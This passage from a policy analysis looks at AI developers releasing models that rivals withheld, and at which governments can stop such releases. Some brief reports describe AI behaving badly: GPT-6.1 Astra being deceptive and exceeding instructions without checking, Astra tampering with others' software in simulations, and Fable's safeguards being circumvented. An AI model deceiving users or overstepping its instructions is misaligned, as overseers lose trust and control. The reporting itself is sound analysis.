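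Withholding then gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D). The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that is 39 per cent for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders, so immediate release would have added more access for defenders than for attackers. If defenders find substitutes faster, release adds more access for attackers. At rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much access for attackers as for defenders after one year.

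Better access for defenders does not settle whether to publish. Commey's main threshold result, for a simplified version of the model, compares controlled access with publication. Let H be the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start, and let L be what society would lose by publishing it if they could never find a substitute. L is smaller than H if publication has other net benefits, such as better defence. With ρ as the rate at which future harms and benefits count for less, publication is better when

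λ_S > ρ × (L / H) / (1 − L / H)

Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year. If H is 10 and the other net benefits of publication are worth 4, then L is 6 and the threshold is 0.525, so publication is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average. If the other benefits are worth only 1, the average wait must be under four months for publication to be better. If opportunistic misuse outweighs all the other benefits, L is greater than H, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

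A rival's release may push λ_S above the threshold, but that does not establish that a second release is harmless, because the threshold assumes that λ_D stays the same. A model that anyone can download also helps defenders, which reduces what they would gain from a second release. The argument for publishing is therefore stronger when a hostile state has stolen or built a substitute that defenders cannot use. Commey examines the case of a state that already has such a substitute and finds that withholding the model no longer limits the state, though it can still prevent opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

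The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how controls can slow defenders. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey points out that nobody has run a controlled comparison, and the case does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack. The staff could use GLM-5.2 only because someone had already published it, which weakens the case for publishing another model.

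Giving selected defenders early access can avoid some of these problems, but only if the defenders can act quickly. If defenders need two years on average to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works 11 per cent of the time. With the rates in Commey's main example, in which defenders need less than five months, it works about 70 per cent of the time.

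Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 7 per cent. Commey chose the ranges for these assumptions for illustration, so the percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent with wider ranges and fell to 8 per cent with narrower ones.

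Nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes. The model treats these times as independent, so it leaves out a leak that reaches everyone at once. The user also has to specify how bad a catastrophe would be. The model doesn't include other developers who might respond to a release by publishing their own AI models, which is the response that matters most for a cascade.

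### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Many AI companies have published policies that state which safeguards they will apply if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Zhang calls these policies "if-then commitments" and notes that it is unclear whether companies would keep them under pressure. Some of the policies take rivals' actions into account.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has the clearest clause on how a developer may respond once another has acted. If another developer releases, without comparable safeguards, a system that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the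 change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

If several developers had such a clause, one developer's optimistic decision could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose that four developers block 90 per cent of attempted misuse and a fifth, which thinks the danger is exaggerated, blocks only 50 per cent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let the other four drop to 51 per cent. If misusers are spread evenly among the five, the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 18 to 49 per cent.

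The requirement not to increase overall risk offers more protection, and it would rule out the change in this example. It would not rule it out if all the misusers had already moved to the fifth developer's model, because the others' safeguards would no longer be stopping anyone. Developers cannot easily tell whether this has happened. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own leaders make that judgment, with advice from a group of safety staff and oversight from a board committee. Even if lowering safeguards is harmful, the most optimistic of four companies may conclude that it is safe, and its decision then gives the other three a reason to reconsider theirs.

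The clause is also one-sided, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards after a rival's careless release but has no counterpart that would lead OpenAI to strengthen them after a rival refuses to release a similar model. The refusal may be better evidence about the danger than the release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may soon change.

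Anthropic changed its commitments before any particular rival had acted. It had warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company removed a promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in version 3.4, effective 8 July.

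Anthropic's argument is about careful developers losing influence to careless ones, so it can apply even if a rival's release reveals nothing new about the danger. But it depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, and a company that is too pessimistic may give up a safeguard that its rivals would have matched. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's forecast will look correct, even if its own decision helped cause the outcome it predicted.

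## Have AI developers taken steps that others held back from?

Since 2019, AI developers have several times released a kind of model that others were withholding. In most of these cases, the others' caution delayed public access by weeks or months but did not prevent it. It is harder to show that the developers who released their models had misjudged the danger, as the unilateralist's curse implies. Some had a rival to beat or a different view of who should control AI, and the feared harm often did not appear.

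### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text with several plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages and looked for signs of misuse.

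OpenAI had described how it made GPT-2, so others could copy the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied it and would publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, because he thought developers should get used to respecting one another's caution before someone built something truly dangerous. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-sized model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published theirs. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily repeat their work, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

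This case fits the model of the curse more closely than the other early ones. Several groups could act and most held back, but two people went ahead on their own judgment. They were probably right about the danger, though. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published its own full model in November, eleven weeks later.

The next case concerned models that turn a written description into a picture. In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, put most would-be users on a waiting list and filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data. Google described a similar model, Imagen, in May but released neither the model nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and biases in the data. In August Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that he trusted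 the public more than a few unelected companies to control such technology. He and the more cautious developers therefore disagreed about who should control the technology as well as about its risks. Stability AI also gained from the publicity and raised about $100 million two months later.

Some of the feared harm followed. Users soon switched off the model's safety filter. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding on a single dark-web forum almost 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse that broke British law. Offenders could make such images with open models on their own computers, where no company could detect what they were doing. People still dispute whether the release did more harm than good, because artists, researchers and small companies also used the model widely.

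The release of ChatGPT was mainly a case of competition. Google had shown a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022, Google executives told staff that false answers could damage the company's reputation more than a small company's. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and said it wanted to learn from users' feedback. The *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI's leaders had also worried that a rival's chatbot might come out first.

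ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Google announced its chatbot in February 2023, and Alphabet, its parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed the chatbot making a factual error. Google had been right about the risk to itself, but its fear for its reputation was only weak evidence that a chatbot would harm the public. Anthropic had not wanted to speed up AI development, but ChatGPT's success did so anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

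### Anthropic restricts Mythos

By 2026 the dispute was about hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release and said broader access would depend on whether it could build better ones.

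Independent tests supported part of this judgment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

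By the end of April, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available. The institute found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Mythos and that it could also complete the simulated attack (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos, but that anyone could already use it (Willison (2026)). On this evidence, OpenAI had taken the step that Anthropic thought too dangerous.

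Later evidence weakened that conclusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which also completed a second simulated attack that the early version had failed to complete. Combining about fifteen tests, Epoch AI estimated that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability (margin of error 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months). OpenAI had probably released a less dangerous model than the one Anthropic was withholding, so the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is only weak evidence that Anthropic was too cautious.

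Anthropic may still have overstated part of the danger. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI found that Mythos was a clear advance in writing exploits but could not determine how much better it was at finding flaws. Compared with the 2025 level, 21 large organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so heavier spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, which is free software that has been heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

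### Anthropic releases Fable 5

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios reports that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered with some safeguards lifted and only to vetted users. When a Fable user makes a risky request in a field such as hacking or biology, the system passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

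In this case, Anthropic itself went ahead after holding back. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, attributing the release to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had therefore met the condition it set in April, at least in its own judgment, and the step it took was safer than the one it had refused. It also had a commercial reason to go ahead, having filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier (Nolan, 2026).

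Anthropic's confidence was partly misplaced. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards to its hacking abilities, and the American government then temporarily restricted exports of both models (Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). But a discovery by researchers is much less serious than an attack, and Anthropic could still tighten the safeguards.

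### Open weights and claims of parity

On 16 June, a week after Fable's release, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore less capable than Mythos, but Z.AI had released it without any lasting control over its use. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models CAISI compared it with.

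Moonshot made a bolder claim when it introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July, saying the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Gordon reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes released a joint test of the model's hacking ability on 23 July. The table gives their results for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. The figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and two news reports on it, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

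| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking, regardless of its skill at ordinary programming. It completed 17 steps of the simulated attack, close to Opus 4.6's 16, so it trailed by about five months. The security company Irregular found Kimi K3 much better than GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest tests (Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

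These scores may understate how useful Kimi K3 was to attackers. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps. An attacker without special access might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

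Both companies knew that open weights could be dangerous. Z.AI had helped write a framework on the subject, although this does not show how it judged GLM-5.2. Moonshot discussed the problem at some length in October, when it introduced an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's hacking skills frank and unusual for a product launch.

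Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 per cent (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore reduced the model's successes by only about a tenth, and the release version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent. Moonshot also reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent. Compared with that model, Moonshot's release added little danger, but freely available models had become much better at exploiting software flaws since July.

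This time, independent tests supported the claim of parity, at least with a model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. They did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

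This is the most important case so far. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to vetted users because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for the public. Five months later Moonshot let anyone download a model of similar ability, which Anthropic's restrictions could not prevent. The restrictions did give defenders about seven months to prepare, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the publication of Moonshot's weights in November. It is too early to know whether that was enough.

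Moonshot measured the model's hacking ability, reduced it slightly and published the model anyway. The evidence doesn't show that it underestimated the danger, and it had strong commercial reasons to publish. Gordon reports that Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and that openness and low prices were winning Chinese developers foreign customers, including the American programming company Cursor. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained its models partly on Claude's answers, Anthropic's public releases may have helped Moonshot catch up.

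### OpenAI withdraws a model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for hacking, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws even in well-protected systems. OpenAI had already delayed the release for this reason, according to The Next Web (2026). On 3 September it gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair weaknesses (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). But it promised access to paying customers within days, while keeping the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). A few days is very little time to repair software. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

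The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model fell slightly short of the bar for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up a product with obvious commercial value, although the deception might have put customers off.

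Rivals kept releasing models of roughly the same class. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one programming test, by 65.7 to 58.2 per cent (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). By mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's results on a test of professional work, reproduced in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), imply that Fable 5.2 was 0.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether either model matched GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public cannot test.

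OpenAI was worried about how this particular model behaved, and nobody else could release it. Even a rival with an equally capable model would not have overridden OpenAI's decision the way Moonshot overrode Anthropic's, because the rival's model might not be as deceptive. OpenAI's restraint could succeed without other developers' cooperation, as long as the company kept the weights secure and did not change its mind.

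The withdrawal also delayed OpenAI only briefly. In the meantime, the company released smaller models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). On 17 November, seven weeks after the withdrawal, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against hacking (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026)).

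### Why did the others move?

The table gives the most likely reason for each release, judging from public statements and circumstances. Nobody outside the companies knows how their leaders weighed the decision.

| Release | Who was holding back | Most likely reason for moving | Did the feared harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI, Leahy and probably other groups | Greater optimism about the danger | No strong sign of it |
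| Stable Diffusion (2022) | OpenAI and Google | A different view of who should have control, and commercial gain | Yes, in part |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Google and Anthropic | Competition and a wish to learn from users | Yes: false answers and faster competition |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Anthropic, with a stronger model | The model was less dangerous | No catastrophe |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic itself, until then | Confidence in new safeguards, and commercial gain | Researchers got past the safeguards |
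| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (June and July 2026) | American companies, which kept similar models closed | Competition through openness | Not clearly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Anthropic, with Mythos 5 | Competition through openness, and similar models already available | Too early to tell |

Only the copying of GPT-2 is a fairly pure case in which the most optimistic developers' judgment decided the outcome, and they seem to have been right. Stable Diffusion comes closest to a harmful step that others had declined to take, but its makers also had different goals from Google and OpenAI. Ignorance of the danger explains little, because the cautious developers had usually announced their fears before anyone else acted. ChatGPT is a partial exception. OpenAI's staff knew that it made mistakes, but its popularity surprised them, so they probably did not foresee how much it would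 speed up their rivals.

### Why the record is skewed

Companies rarely announce that they have shelved a model, and even the two best-known refusals of 2026 first became public through the press. *Fortune* revealed the existence of Mythos in March after a data leak, and OpenAI confirmed the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If several companies each consider a step and all reject it, there may be no leak or announcement, and journalists may have no reason to ask about it.

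A list of known episodes cannot establish how often the curse operates. If steps that every developer rejects are reported less often than steps someone takes, harmful steps will look harder to prevent than they are. Suppose that five naive developers with independent errors consider 100 steps with V* = −1. About 58 of these steps are taken by at least one developer, and all five reject the other 42. If outsiders hear of every step taken but only one in ten of those rejected by everyone, they will count 58 taken and about 4 rejected, and conclude that someone takes a harmful step 93 per cent of the time. If the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true rate falls to 41 per cent, but outsiders would still estimate 87 per cent.

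The record can also make the curse look less serious than it is. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, and five naive developers judge them with independent errors, about 63 per cent of the steps taken will be good. The developers who held back will therefore usually look timid in hindsight, even though more than half of the harmful steps also go ahead.

The risk of rare disasters is even harder to judge from so few cases. If each of ten releases had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that none of them caused one.

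## Does the most permissive country decide for everyone?

A national law can stop a developer that underestimates the harm in a step, but only if the government can enforce the law against that developer. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law applies, deferring to national law would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". The country with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

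Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to permit the same harmful step, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly permitting it. If their errors are independent, all ten forbid the step with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so at least one permits it 65 per cent of the time. Governments that read the same studies and copy one another's laws will share some errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one permits the step falls to about 40 per cent, still four times the risk if one such government decided for the whole world.

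A government can also permit a step without judging it. Most activities are legal until someone forbids them, so a country that has never studied the dangers of a step allows it by default. If even one of the ten countries is in that position, the step is certain to be legal somewhere.

### When is permission in one country enough?

A country's permission matters only if a developer can use it. Suppose each of the ten countries has one developer able to take the step, and each developer would also wrongly choose to take it 10 per cent of the time.

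| Situation | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| No country regulates the step | 65% |
| Each country regulates it, and developers stay where they are | 10% |
| Each country regulates it, and developers can move anywhere | 42% |

If developers can't move between countries, a mistake requires a government and a developer in the same country to both misjudge the risk. If they can move, an optimistic developer from any country can relocate to one with a permissive government. National laws therefore help a great deal even when countries don't coordinate, but mobility removes much of the benefit.

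A frontier developer needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, which are hard to move quickly. Almost all such developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments matter far more than the rest. With only two governments deciding, the chance that at least one wrongly permits the step is 19 per cent. Other countries want to join them. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) describes a South Korean state competition to develop Korean-language models and quotes an analyst who expects Middle Eastern countries to build their own.

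The effects must also cross borders. A country that licenses unsafe driverless cars mainly endangers people on its own roads, whereas people anywhere can download published weights. A hosted model falls in between, because its developer can try to block customers in particular countries.

### When does the strictest country set the standard?

Strict rules can spread too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named one way this happens in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules, and making one compliant product for the whole world may be cheaper than making several versions.

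The effect is weaker when a company can easily divide its market. When Meta published its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that could interpret images. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. It did not change the models for users elsewhere.

A government that controls the supply of chips can also limit what developers do under another country's laws. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the analyst Neil Shah told Gordon that this is why Chinese companies are not at the cutting edge. But Shah added that China has its own chips and software. The restrictions also hold back Chinese developers whether or not a particular model is dangerous, and they do nothing about models those developers can already build.

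### What can each government stop?

The European Union has the broadest written powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

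However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may know about a training run they have no power to stop.

The American federal government relies mostly on cooperation. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval for developing,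 publishing or releasing a model.

Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August. It covers closed models but not open-weight ones, according to 高's report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). The level of hacking ability that brings a model under the framework is secret. The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, six companies signed further commitments on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

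California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to stop a release. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

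Congress may override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. A Senate draft would also override them but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single national rule would stop the most permissive state from deciding for the country, but it would also stop a strict state from raising the standard. The result therefore depends on how strong the national rule is. According to 高, OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong.

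China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops without offering them to that public. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Measures do not require a separate licence to train a model or publish its weights. But the Chinese government can also put pressure on companies in many informal ways, so its written rules probably understate its power.

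| Government | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop the release of a hosted model? | Can it stop the publication of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes, within the EU, but without advance approval | It can order a withdrawal and impose fines, but cannot recover copies |
| United States (federal) | No specific power | It has used export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Doubtful, and the voluntary framework leaves out open weights |
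| California | No | No | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | No | No | No |
| China | No specific power in the Measures | Yes, if the service is for the Chinese public | No general licence so far, but draft export controls could change this |

None of these governments has a specific legal power to stop a dangerous training run, so a developer does not need to look for a permissive country to carry one out. Governments also have the most control over hosted models, which a developer can still withdraw, and the least over open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

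### The American restrictions of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users, the American government restricted both. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, a source at the company told Axios (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). A formal letter that evening required a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

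The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the government's letter. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

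It is unclear whether the order was lawful, and a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user who sends a question to a hosted model receives an answer but not the weights or source code. American officials had previously treated similar cloud services as outside export law. The government could reply that foreign companies can use the answers to copy some of a model's abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order imposed the mandatory approval that the president's executive order had ruled out ten days earlier.

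Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after almost three weeks without it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

One cautious government had therefore decided for the whole world, as in the veto case, where the most pessimistic judgment prevails. The government may also have been mistaken. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable had in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it also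 said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

The episode also shows how one country's demands can change a product everywhere. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter applied even to users in countries whose governments had not objected, and it blocked harmless programming requests more often.

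### OpenAI's limited preview

The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently, by asking for restrictions before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices made the request while they were still working out how to test new models. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

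OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. After more government testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first described the government as having given a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

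That describes the executive order correctly, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so a request carried an implied threat. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security. The government may therefore be able to delay a large American company's release for a few weeks without clear legal power. It would have much less influence over a foreign developer, or over a small group that published weights without telling anyone first.

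### Did users turn to Chinese models?

Four days after the order, Gordon reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, all came from Chinese developers. This is weak evidence that customers switched because of the order. The ranking covered the previous week, and Fable was available until that Friday evening. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. Price is a likely reason, since Fable 5 cost 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro for the same amount of output.

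Other signs concern what people expected. Shares in Z.AI rose more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order, the day it released its GLM-5.2 model. The company advertised open models as ones that no government could suddenly take away. Analysts told Gordon that foreign companies and governments would now consider alternatives to American models. Showing that they switched would require comparing Fable's former customers with similar customers who had never used it. The three-week interruption may have been too short to make many of them switch, especially as Anthropic's older models remained available.

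A permissive country can undermine a strict one even if no developers move there, because customers can use the permissive country's products instead. If the strict country's models are safer, its rules could even increase total harm. A ban does the most good when customers have no close substitute for the banned product.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted remote use.

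The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and it promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The exemption makes sense because a licence for something anyone can download would achieve little, but it means the controls can only work before the first publication. If the final rules require even a simplified licence before publication, Beijing will have a chance to stop a dangerous release that Washington's voluntary framework does not cover.

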